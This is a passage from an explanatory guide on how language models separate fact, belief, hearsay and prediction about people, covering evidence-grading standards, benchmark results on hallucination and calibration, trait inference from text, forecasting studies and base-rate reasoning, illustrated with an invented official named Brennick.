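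The directive grew out of the failed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which the National Intelligence University lists among those that used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress required reviews of how well the agencies express uncertainty, and the directive's first version followed in 2007. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, by Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, reports two controlled experiments that found practical limits on how reliably people could use such standards to assess intelligence reports. The directive also tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments merely to reduce the risk of being wrong. That is sound advice for a report to a few officials, but less so for a chatbot that may repeat a judgment about a private person to anyone who asks.

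The directive does not cover purely law enforcement information. UK police have their own system, 3×5×2, in which an officer grades the source and the information separately. The source is reliable (1), untested (2) or not reliable (3). The information gets an A if the source knows it directly, a B if the source knows it indirectly but other information supports it, and a C if the source knows it only indirectly. D means nobody can tell how the source knows it, and E means the officer suspects it is false. A final code controls sharing. If a former colleague saw Brennick alter a tender and has never spoken to the police before, her report would be graded 2A. If she only heard about it from a friend, it would be graded 2C.

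Grading the source and the information separately keeps gossip from seeming more credible because a trustworthy person repeated it, which a single score for "source quality" would allow. But "untested" covers both an anonymous caller and a respected auditor on first contact, and no grade shows whether a claim is about the past or the future. "She destroyed the files" and "she is going to destroy the files" could both be graded 2C. The grades also offer no protection once someone copies the sentence without them. EU law addresses part of this by requiring police to distinguish, as far as possible, facts about people from personal assessments of them.

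Wikipedia's editors are closer to a chatbot's position, because they write about living people for the general public. Their policy requires them to immediately remove any contentious claim about a living person that has no source or a poor one. If several major newspapers report an allegation that a politician had an affair, the politician's biography may include the allegation but may not state that the affair took place. If someone who is not a public figure is accused of a crime, editors must seriously consider leaving out the accusation until a court convicts that person. Editors may cite forecasts by recognised experts but may not make their own. They also may not combine sources to reach a conclusion found in none of them.

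These rules demand more evidence where a mistake would do more harm. They also make removal the default, and a model should copy that default for accusations. The ban on combining sources is too strict for an assistant, because it would exclude the inference that Brennick knew about her cousin even if a user had asked the model to weigh that evidence. The larger weakness is that most of the checking happens after publication. In January 2009, when the policy on living people was already in force, editors changed the pages of the US senators Edward Kennedy and Robert Byrd to say, falsely, that both men had died. Other editors soon removed these edits. No editors correct a chatbot's answer later, so the model has to sort its claims before the user sees them.

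### How well models make these distinctions

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, the best-known test of whether models can keep fact, belief and knowledge apart. Its 13,000 multiple-choice questions come from putting each of 1,000 sentences into 13 templates. The sentences cover ten subjects, such as history and medicine, and half of them have a detail altered to make them false. Some templates are about the world, as in "I know that p. Is it true that p?" Others are about a person, as in "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?", where the answer is yes whether or not p is true. Further templates give the belief to "James" or "Mary", or put one person's knowledge inside another's, as in "James knows that Mary knows that p".

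In the 2024 results, models confirmed that a user held a stated belief 92.1% of the time when the belief was true, but 54.4% when it was false. A model might tell someone who said they believed cracking their knuckles causes arthritis that they did not believe it. Models did better, at 80.7%, when the false belief belonged to another person, such as James or Mary.

The journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 and covers 24 models. According to the publisher's press release, Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models from GPT-4o (May 2024) onwards were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, compared with 38.6% for older models. When the belief was someone else's, the newer models' accuracy fell by only 1.6% if it was false. The newer models also correctly judged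 91.1% of true statements and 91.5% of false ones. Individual models differed widely, however. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, reports accuracy on users' false beliefs of 64.4% for GPT-4o and 14.4% for DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

These models are old by late 2026. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* reran the belief task on ten models with downloadable weights, including four from the 2026 Qwen 3.5 family. Three of those four confirmed only 28% to 35% of false beliefs, and the fourth confirmed 85%. With a reminder that the job was not fact checking, all four reached at least 87%. Accuracy also depended on the phrase introducing the claim. Averaged over the ten models, it was 50 points lower for false claims than for true ones after "I vaguely remember",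 but 14 points higher after "I seriously doubt".

The reminder's effect suggests that the models could mostly tell belief from fact once it was clear which one the user meant. Misreading the user's meaning is easier to correct than a missing ability, but the rerun did not include the leading closed models.

KaBLE tests whether a model understands a user's statements about belief, but not whether the model marks its own claims. A model with a perfect score could still write "Brennick hid her interest in the contract" based on a document that shows only a charge.

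Other tests come closer to the sorting questions. In *Zero-Shot Belief*, Murzaku and Rambow (2025) asked models to label who vouches for each event in news text. In "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers", the writer vouches that the company said this, but only the company vouches for the phasing out. DeepSeek R1 had an F1 score of 77.6% on events the writer vouched for and 25.3% on events a cited source vouched for, and the second score was the best of any model. F1 combines the share of correct labels a model finds with the share of its labels that are correct. DeepSeek R1's most common error was naming the wrong source, often the writer instead of the person cited. It also tended to treat future events as settled, for example by labelling the purchase in "Mary offered to buy an apple" as true or probable. Scoring required an exact match on source, event and label. The models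 date from early 2025 or before, so current models would probably do better.

Late-2026 models tested on hearsay discount it only slightly. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models an everyday scene and asked how likely a statement about it was, before and after adding one piece of information, which was worded as something "you learned" or something "someone said". For OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol, evidence against the statement lowered its probability by 24.7 points with the "you learned" wording and 16.5 with "someone said", while evidence in favour raised it by 25.9 and 23.3. Averaged over both directions, hearsay from an unnamed person had 79% of the effect of a stated fact. The figure was about 85% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 86% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Jhang does not say what the right discount would be, and nobody had a reason to lie about these everyday scenes. But so small a discount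 would be a serious mistake for an unnamed colleague's accusation against Brennick.

Smaller models also respond to how a claim is presented, though not always for good reasons. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, presented 18 models of up to 30 billion parameters with false claims in 19 styles. As one would hope, appeals to an authority persuaded the models more than most styles did, and "my brother believes" persuaded them less. But talking to the model as if to a small child, which adds no evidence, was among the most persuasive styles.

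Recognising a rule about assertion is also different from following it. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Most recognised that a speaker can't sensibly assert this, and they accepted the same words far more often when the speaker was only reading the first half from a worksheet. The researchers then asked each model what a speaker in a given state of belief could say, and separately which states of belief a speaker of a given sentence could be in. The two sets of answers did not match. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models learned this paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers. If so, a model might correctly explain why speakers shouldn't assert guesses and still assert its own.

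Models' own answers also support this. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), models answered questions about a set of documents for reporting tasks. They rarely invented facts, but they presented a senator's opinion at a hearing as an uncontested statement about the dangers of TikTok. Even when they hedged with "is seen as", they left out who saw it that way, just as "is expected to resign" leaves out who expects it.

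Software that checks the answers can make the opposite mistake. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes an automated judge that treated one AI agent's report of another's error as a false claim by the first agent. If the accusation against Brennick were false, such a judge would mark down "a former colleague says Brennick steered the contract to her cousin", although the sentence is accurate. A developer who relied on those scores would teach the model to drop the accusation or, worse, to ignore the difference between repeating it and making it.

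## Checking whether a model knows a fact about a person

It is easiest to tell whether a claim is a fact or a prediction when the model has a document to check. Often it has none and must answer from what its parameters retained from training. If a user asks who employed Oda Brennick before she became treasurer of Saltmere, the model may reproduce a line from an old newsletter, or it may guess an employer that seems plausible for a harbour treasurer. The two answers look alike. Signals inside the model partly distinguish them, and a developer can also estimate how reliable an answer is without looking inside the model.

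### Familiar names

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate program that rewrites this list as a sum of a few patterns, called *features*, drawn from a much larger set. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used this tool to look for features that track whether a model recognises a name. The researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They compared how often each feature was active on known and unknown names.

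Some features were active almost only on one group, and the best of them worked for all four kinds of subject. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and "LeBron James". Another was active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and on "Wilson Brown", a player who does not exist.

These features also affect whether the model answers. The chat version of the smaller Gemma 2 model declined some of the 100 questions it was given about unknown subjects. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model declined nearly all of them, as well as a question about a famous player. Removing the feature from the model's weights sharply reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in two larger models. Part of the mechanism seems to be that the components that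 normally extract facts from a name attend less to unfamiliar names.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to decline to answer by default. Features that lead to "I can't answer" are active in any conversation with a user, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model declines when asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, because nothing about that name suppresses the default. When researchers artificially activated the known-name features, it assigned Batkin a seemingly random sport.

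This arrangement can produce confident errors because the features can respond to a familiar name even when the model can't recall the fact requested. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to suppress its default refusal, but the model had no title to recall, so it produced a plausible one. Strongly inhibiting the known-name features made it decline. Without intervention, it also declined the same question about a less well-known researcher. This account is incomplete, since the experiments needed unusually strong interventions and activating the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline a question about Michael Jordan.

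A model could make the same mistake with Brennick. After training on a hundred articles about the dredging contract, it might recognize her name even if none of them mentioned her previous job. It would presumably also recognize the name of a plumber called Michael Jordan, because of the basketball player.

### Five ways to get a confidence figure

The confidence figure that takes the least computation is a probability the model has already produced. The developer poses the question as multiple choice, reads the probability of each option's letter, and divides the chosen letter's probability by the total for all the letters. If four possible employers get 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, confidence in the first is 0.30 ÷ 0.50, or 60%. This takes a single run but requires access to the probabilities, which, as Terranova and colleagues note, leading commercial models often don't provide. The method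 also fails badly if Brennick's real employer is not among the options, because the four wrong answers' shares still add up to 100%. When the model answers in free prose, the developer can at least restrict the calculation to the tokens that name the employer, so that fluent wording around the name does not inflate the figure.

Asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage adds one sentence to the prompt and works with any product, but it was the worst-calibrated method in Terranova and colleagues' multiple-choice tests. A yes-or-no question can also mislead, since Gemma 2 still leaned towards "yes" when Ferrando and colleagues asked whether it was sure it knew a subject it had got entirely wrong. The ranking of methods also depends on the model's training. Terranova and colleagues found that training a model to follow instructions improved the calibration of its stated confidence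 but worsened that of token probabilities and repeated sampling, though both got better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A developer therefore has to measure calibration again for each new model.

Repeated sampling treats disagreement among a model's own answers as a sign of invention. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, put the same question to the model K more times and have a second model judge whether each new answer contradicts a given sentence in the first. The confidence in that sentence is

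1 − (number of contradicting answers ÷ K).

Sampling needs no access to the model's internals, but it takes a lot of computation. With K = 10, checking a biography of twenty sentences that each make one claim takes ten more biographies and 200 comparisons. Sampling would have exposed the three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai. It is much less effective at catching a repeated error, such as a birthplace that a model guesses from a surname every time.

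A *probe* is a small classifier that reads the model's internal state. To build one, a developer collects questions with known answers, records the model's state just before it answers each one, and trains the classifier to pick out the answers that will be wrong. Running a probe adds almost no computation per answer, but building it requires the model's weights and a good supply of checked answers. Ferrando and colleagues tried a very simple version, a single feature with a threshold, on a small Gemma chat model. In ordinary text, this feature responds to passages such as a police statement that does not disclose a man's condition. Given one right and one wrong answer, it would rank them correctly about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers left basketball players out of this test because the model declined nearly every question about them, so the result covers only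 films, cities and songs. Probes typically fail on questions unlike those used to build them, so a probe built on other topics may work poorly on questions about people.

Checking against retrieved pages is the slowest method, but the only one that brings in evidence from outside the model. The system splits an answer into claims, searches for each one, and records whether a page supports it, contradicts it or does not mention it. The other four methods show, at best, whether the model is likely to be recalling something, and what it recalls may be wrong. A sensible design uses those faster methods to decide which claims to search for first, and the retrieved pages to decide what to state.

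### Tests on real people

PersonQA is OpenAI's test of questions and publicly available facts about people. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, from April 2025, reports how often each model answered correctly ("accuracy") and how often it hallucinated. The programmer Simon Willison, who republished the scores, could find no further details of the test. Later system cards define the hallucination rate as how often the model answered incorrectly. If both rates are shares of all the questions, the remainder should be the questions the model did not answer.

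The table adds figures from three sources. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's Deep Research feature gets an upgrade and becomes widely available* gives those for OpenAI's research tool, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives those for two systems with web search, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives those for two models with downloadable weights. Percentages are rounded.

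| Model | Published in 2025 | Web search | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research | February | Yes | 86% | 13% | 1% |
| o1 | April | No | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | April | No | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | April | No | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| o3 | July | Yes | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| ChatGPT agent | July | Yes | 94% | 4% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | August | No | 30% | 49% | 21% |
| gpt-oss-20b | August | No | 16% | 53% | 31% |

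Without search, o3 got more questions right than the older o1 but also gave twice as many wrong answers. OpenAI observed that o3 makes more claims, both true and false. This fits the last column, which shows that o1 left 37% of the questions unanswered and o3 only 8%. Of the questions they answered, o1 got about 75% right and o3 about 64%, so users had more reason to doubt an answer from o3, despite its higher "accuracy".

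Search made a much larger difference, cutting o3's wrong answers from 33% to 2%. Smaller differences between months may mean little. The Decoder gives o1's accuracy as 55% in February, against 47% in April. OpenAI's reported rate of wrong answers for o4-mini fell from 48% in April to 36% in August, while the model's accuracy stayed at 36%.

These models are all old by late 2026, and OpenAI has since reported hallucinations in other ways. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the flagged error. But these conversations are unusually difficult and not specifically about people, so the results are not comparable with the earlier PersonQA results. Guessing remains common. Keenable's overview of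 early test results, *GPT-6 Astra is elite at agents, math and cyber*, reports that Astra's hallucination rate is 51% on AA-Omniscience, a general knowledge test, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That rate is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it did not answer correctly.

PersonQA's questions have definite answers, but people often ask chatbots for a whole life story. FActScore, a public benchmark, consists of prompts for biographies of notable people, and the individual claims in each biography are scored. For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI used o3 to list the factual claims in each answer. Other copies of o3 then searched the web to check the claims in batches of ten, marking each as true, false or unsure. On FActScore and the similar LongFact questions, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, both with and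 without search.

A model that checks facts also makes mistakes. OpenAI compared a similar automated grader with human checkers on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and they agreed on 75% of claims. When staff examined the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did, which suggests that human checking is a less reliable standard than people might assume.

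Per-claim error rates also make biographies look more reliable than they are. If each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong and errors are independent, a biography with twenty claims has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of containing at least one error. At 1% per claim, the chance is still 18%.

### Why little-known people fare worse

Both tests favour people who have been written about. PersonQA uses publicly available facts, and FActScore uses notable people. A model's answers about Brennick, who appears in some minutes and a local paper, would probably be worse than either test suggests.

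A theorem by Kalai and colleagues about facts that appear only once in the training data gives an idea of how much worse models do on lesser-known people. If the birthdays of 1% of heads of government and 60% of local treasurers appear only once, a model that has just finished pretraining should get at least roughly those shares of birthdays wrong.

An average can easily hide such a gap. If a model gets 95% of facts right for famous people and 30% for obscure ones, and 90% of the test questions are about famous people, its overall score is 88.5%. OpenAI's system cards give one PersonQA average for each model. A more useful report would group the questions by how much has been written about each person, for example by the number of web pages that mention them.

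If the account of name features is right, confident errors may be most common for moderately well-known people rather than the most obscure, because the model recognises their names but lacks their details. It would usually decline to answer about a completely unfamiliar name and usually be correct about someone very famous. A local official in the middle of a scandal is a good example of someone in between.

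Model size matters too. On PersonQA, gpt-oss-20b gave about half as many right answers as gpt-oss-120b and slightly more wrong answers. OpenAI expected both to do worse than o4-mini because smaller models know less about the world. A developer who switches to a smaller model should expect there to be more people it knows little about, and should repeat the tests.

### Errors that survive a search

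Search helps most when many pages agree about a person. For someone like Brennick there may be three pages, and one of them may be about somebody else. Suppose the harbour authority's website gives the date of her appointment, and a trade newsletter reports that a different Oda Brennick, a warehouse manager in another country, left a firm called Marlow Freight in 2022 after an audit. A model might combine the two and write, "Brennick left Marlow Freight after an audit in 2022 and became treasurer of Saltmere in 2023." This would be wrong even though each half has a genuine citation and the dates fit.

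A program that compares each half of the sentence with its own source will pass both halves. The mistake is the unstated claim that the two pages describe the same woman, which no citation supports. The system should therefore state this claim and test it like any other. The claim should pass only if the pages share a detail that few people have in common. A career in shipping would be weak evidence in a port town, but a matching date of birth or a photograph of the same person would be much stronger.

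In other cases the page is about the right person but does not support the sentence. For example, "Marlow Freight employed Brennick until 2023" might cite an article that mentions only that she once advised the firm on a tender. The link works and both names appear, so a keyword check finds nothing wrong. A better check gives a second model only the sentence and the cited passage, and asks it to point to the words that establish the employment and the date. If it can't, the answer should keep only what the passage supports, in this case that she once advised the firm on a tender.

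Reading the citations carefully will not reveal what the search missed. Willison (2025) makes this point about Deep Research, which can omit crucial details because its searches never found them. If a newspaper corrected its story about Brennick a week later and the search returned only the original, every citation in the answer would still match its source. A partial remedy is to search specifically for anything that would overturn the claim, such as a correction, an acquittal or an obituary.

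The page may also be wrong. OpenAI investigated why ChatGPT agent had scored below o3 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and found that the agent's more thorough research had exposed possible flaws in the answer key. OpenAI reports that Wikipedia may have been inaccurate in some cases, and a system that repeated Wikipedia in those cases would have been marked correct.

### Five answers about a former employer

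Suppose that a user asks who employed Brennick immediately before she became treasurer, and the model's draft answer is Marlow Freight. The developer's system puts the same question to the model five more times, without search:

1. Marlow Freight.
2. Marlow Freight, where she was an accountant.
3. The accountancy firm Pell & Sons.
4. Marlow Freight.
5. I have no reliable information about her earlier career.

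The agreement rate depends on what the system does with the fifth answer.

| Counting rule | Calculation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Count only contradictions | 1 − 1/5 | 80% |
| Count answers that name Marlow Freight | 3/5 | 60% |
| Ignore answers that name no employer | 3/4 | 75% |

Liu and Cohan's formula gives 80%, because "I have no reliable information" does not contradict the draft. If the model had declined all five times, the formula would have given 100%. A developer should therefore use the 60% figure for questions about obscure people, where declining is often the right response. The third answer contradicts the draft only because of the word "immediately". Without it, Brennick could have worked for both firms.

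Three matches out of five samples are compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and even a precise rate would show only how often the model gives the same answer. To find out how often answers with 60% agreement are right, the developer would need to test the model on similar people whose employers are on record. If such answers turned out to be right 35% of the time, Marlow Freight would probably be wrong, and the model should not offer it even as a probable answer.

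The search results determine what the model may state. If the harbour authority's announcement of Brennick's appointment says she joined from Pell & Sons, the model can state that as fact and cite the announcement, even though only one sample in five agreed. If the search finds only the newsletter about the warehouse manager, the model should say it found no reliable record of Brennick's previous employer. The newsletter may also explain the three matching answers, because a model trained on it could have attributed the warehouse manager's job to the treasurer.

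If no search is possible, the model should say that it doesn't know. If five answers had matched, and earlier tests on similar people had shown such answers to be right about 90% of the time, the model could instead name Marlow Freight and add that it had not confirmed this. It should still leave out the audit, however often the samples repeated it, because that detail suggests wrongdoing and the model has no source for it.

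## How well models infer traits and predict individual behaviour

Some questions about a person can't be answered from any document. A user may paste in a few anonymous posts and ask a model how old the writer is, which requires inferring a hidden trait. Other questions call for predictions. A user may ask how Oda Brennick, a public figure whose earlier votes appear in the minutes, will vote on next year's harbour dues. Or a landlord may ask whether an applicant, a private person with hardly any public record, will keep up with her rent. Models perform very differently on these three tasks, so a good score on one is no reason to trust a model's confident answer on another.

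### Inferring traits from text

Given a comment about always getting stuck at a junction "waiting for a hook turn", GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers often make that manoeuvre. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested how accurately models make such inferences. It used 5,814 comments from 520 public Reddit profiles and asked nine models to infer eight attributes, including age, sex, location and income. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%). After software had removed place names and other obvious details from the comments, GPT-4 still got about 55% of locations right, down from 86%.

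These figures measure agreement with careful readers, who could sometimes be wrong. The researchers labelled the Reddit profiles themselves, sometimes with the help of a search engine, without asking the users. They kept only labels of which they were at least "quite certain". That left 1,066 labels, or about two of the eight attributes per profile. The 85.5% therefore applies to traits that people reveal in their writing. The test doesn't cover a typical user's other six attributes, on which a model would probably do much worse.

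The profiles are too sensitive to publish, so other researchers cannot simply rerun the test. *SPARC* (2026) describes a public substitute, SynthPAI, a set of over 7,800 comments that language models wrote while playing invented people. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, used only three texts, but their writers' ages were on record. Students aged 17, 28 and 45 had answered the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand. The 17-year-old wrote the most formal answer, and the 45-year-old wrote about hockey tickets. Six models had to match the answers to three labels giving age and sex. In a separate test without labels, they estimated each writer's age.

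| Model | Correct matches | Average stated confidence | Youngest writer's age about right, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 0% |

Three of the models did no better than the 33% expected from random matching, yet reported fairly high confidence. For five of the six, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when the model was wrong. Lee used only three texts, chosen because they contradict the stereotype, so the results can't be used to estimate how often models make this mistake. They do suggest that it happens because models treat formal phrasing as a sign of age. A one-sentence reminder that writers adapt to their audience raised one model's accuracy by 21 points but had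 no detectable effect on the three weakest.

Personality is harder to infer than age or location. Psychologists usually measure it with questionnaires on five broad traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models' estimates from people's writing correlated at about 0.25 to 0.40 with the writers' own questionnaire scores. A correlation of 0.3 means the estimates account for 9% (0.3²) of the variation in scores between people. *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (2025) used longer and more natural material, transcripts of real interviews, and still found limited agreement with measured traits for most methods.

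A small average error can hide this weakness. If most people score near 3.5 on a five-point scale, a model that answers 3.5 for everyone will rarely be far off, even though it doesn't distinguish between people. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar pattern in many of its tests, where models' estimates stayed near the population average or the model's own default. The clearest exception, GPT-4, succeeded only on some traits. So if a model writes that Brennick is probably conscientious, it may be describing people in general.

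### Predicting what public figures will do

Overall, the best AI systems now forecast public events about as well as the best people. ForecastBench, a continuing test, compares them with *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional forecasting record. Some of its questions come from prediction markets, and software generates the others from data such as share prices. Scores run from 0 to 100, and an uninformed guess scores 50, according to Epoch AI, a research group. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that on 20 April 2026 the superforecasters' median forecast scored 70.9 and the best AI system scored 67.9. By July, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the organisers announced in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

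The superforecasters' predictions in that comparison date from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated little, whereas they normally discuss and revise their forecasts. It also points out that some systems may be copying the market, since forecasts by an older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Both points are fair, though Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' services.

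The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of an old baseline by running new tournaments, such as one in early 2026 with 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that in the next tournament, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question. That gap, down from 20 points a year earlier, is well within chance, though individual professionals still took the top four places.

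Models may be weaker on conditional questions, such as whether Brennick will resign if a court convicts her. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes a test from about a year earlier in which models did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander spoke to thought models were still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions.

These scores combine all questions, including ones such as whether July will break a temperature record, which don't test how well a model can predict what a politician will do. On questions from prediction markets, *Analytica* (2026) found that models did best on widely publicised events involving figures such as Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Some of those events date from 2024, so the models may have seen the outcomes in training. Much less is written about someone like a harbour treasurer, so the models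 may not predict that person's behaviour as well.

Politicians' votes provide a cleaner test, because each vote is on record and the score of a simple guess is easy to calculate. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) had models vote as each of 710 members on up to 47 proposals. The model received the member's name, age, country and party, and speeches from the debate with names removed. The best model, whose training data ended before the first vote, had an average F1 score of 0.793 across the three kinds of vote, weighted by how common each was. Always guessing "for" would have scored 0.666.

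Much of that gain came from knowing the national party, which was the strongest predictor of a vote. The model almost never predicted an abstention. For centre-left groups, it usually got the group's position right, and most of its errors concerned members who voted against their group. A user who asks about one politician often wants to know whether she will break with her colleagues, and such a forecast is least useful for that question.

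The same weakness appears in a test on judges. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, asked ten models how a US Supreme Court justice had answered the main question in a case. They withheld the justice's name, so the models couldn't recall the vote, and supplied a profile of the justice's legal philosophy drawn from earlier opinions. Each of the 110 cases supplied one opinion from the winning side and one from the losing side. Without a profile, a model must give the same answer for both, so it scores exactly 50%. With profiles, the models averaged 61.7%, and the best reached 71.2%. They correctly predicted the answers of 83% of the justices on the winning side but only 41% of the dissenters. Naming the justice might improve accuracy, but would make it hard to separate forecasting from memory.

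### Predicting what private people will do

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg et al., 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, the best-known evidence on the limits of predicting people's lives. The organisers gave 160 research teams data on 4,242 American families, with nearly 13,000 variables collected between the child's birth and age nine. The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had faced eviction. The organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes they had held back.

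They measured accuracy with R², which is 0 for a prediction no better than giving everyone the average and 1 for a perfect one. The best entries reached about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple regression with four variables did nearly as well. Three of the variables described the mother, and the fourth was the outcome, or something close to it, measured at age nine. The teams worked before modern language models, and a newer system might predict better from the same data, but the data would still not include a job loss or an illness that came after the last survey. The landlord's question about rent is similar to the one about eviction, and the landlord has far less data.

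Results from simulations of individuals seem more encouraging. Park and colleagues, in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), interviewed more than 1,000 Americans, gave a model each transcript and had it answer surveys as that person would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports an accuracy of 0.83 on a long-running survey of American attitudes, against 0.74 for a model that knew only the person's demographics. On economic games, accuracy was 0.66. Kreutner and colleagues cite 85% for the survey.

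These normalised figures divide the model's accuracy by how consistently people repeat their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeats 80% of her answers, a score of 0.83 means the model matches about 66% of her answers. The model also scored only nine points higher with the two-hour interview than with a few demographic facts. And accurately predicting someone's questionnaire answers is very different from predicting what she will do in three years' time.

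Researchers call such a simulation a *digital twin*. Later studies have found that personal data helps these twins only a little. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared twins on 164 outcomes with the people they simulated. Twins given rich personal data were modestly more accurate than a model given no information about the person, but not significantly more accurate than one given only demographics. The personal data did help somewhat in ranking people relative to one another. The twins' answers also varied less than real people's, and on 105 of the outcomes their average differed significantly from the human average.

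Much of the work in 2026 uses Twin-2K-500, a dataset of 2,058 people who each answered 500 questions (*Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, 2026). Researchers hold back 88 of the answers and ask a model to predict them from the rest. The simplest method is to paste a person's other answers into the prompt. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) tested this method with a small model, gpt-5.4-nano, and no other method that read the full set of answers beat it in both rounds of the survey.

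A person's stated intentions may not help much either. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Words or Deeds?*, had eight models predict whether people would cooperate with an AI agent over several rounds. When people had announced what they would do, giving the models the conversation as well as people's earlier choices barely changed overall accuracy. It improved predictions for people who kept their word and worsened them for those who broke it. A model could easily make the same mistake by trusting an applicant's promise to pay on time.

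### A flag that is wrong seven times in ten

Even a predictor much better than those in the Fragile Families Challenge can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose that 5% of tenants in Saltmere will fall behind on their rent next year. A tool flags 80% of those who will, and correctly clears 90% of those who won't. Among 1,000 tenants, the results look like this:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
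|---|---|---|---|
| Will fall behind | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Will not fall behind | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flagged tenants fall behind, which is 29.6%. Bayes' rule gives the same figure directly:

(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.04 ÷ 0.135 ≈ 0.30.

If a model says that each flagged tenant "will fall behind", it will be wrong about seven times in ten. The flag is still informative, because a tenant's chance of falling behind is 5% before screening, 30% if the tool flags them and about 1% if it clears them.

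The tool is right about 89.5% of tenants, but a tool that cleared everyone would be right about 95% and would identify nobody in trouble. Overall accuracy mostly reflects how rare the outcome is. The share of flags that are right also depends on the group. If 20% of tenants fell behind, two-thirds of the same tool's flags would be right. A developer who tests the tool in one town can't assume that 30% of its flags will be right in another without checking the base rate there.

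Even a correct rate for a group doesn't justify stating flatly what one member will do. The flag doesn't distinguish the 40 tenants who will fall behind from the 95 who won't. Each person also belongs to many groups, whose rates can differ. Perhaps 5% of treasurers resign in a given year, 12% of officials with Brennick's length of service do, and 30% of officials who face charges do. All three rates can be correct, and if a model quotes one without naming the group, readers can't see which choice of group produced the number. Saying that someone "will" do something is wrong less often when the rate is higher, but the odds alone still aren't enough to know the result, as with the ticket in a large lottery.

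### When a prediction changes its outcome

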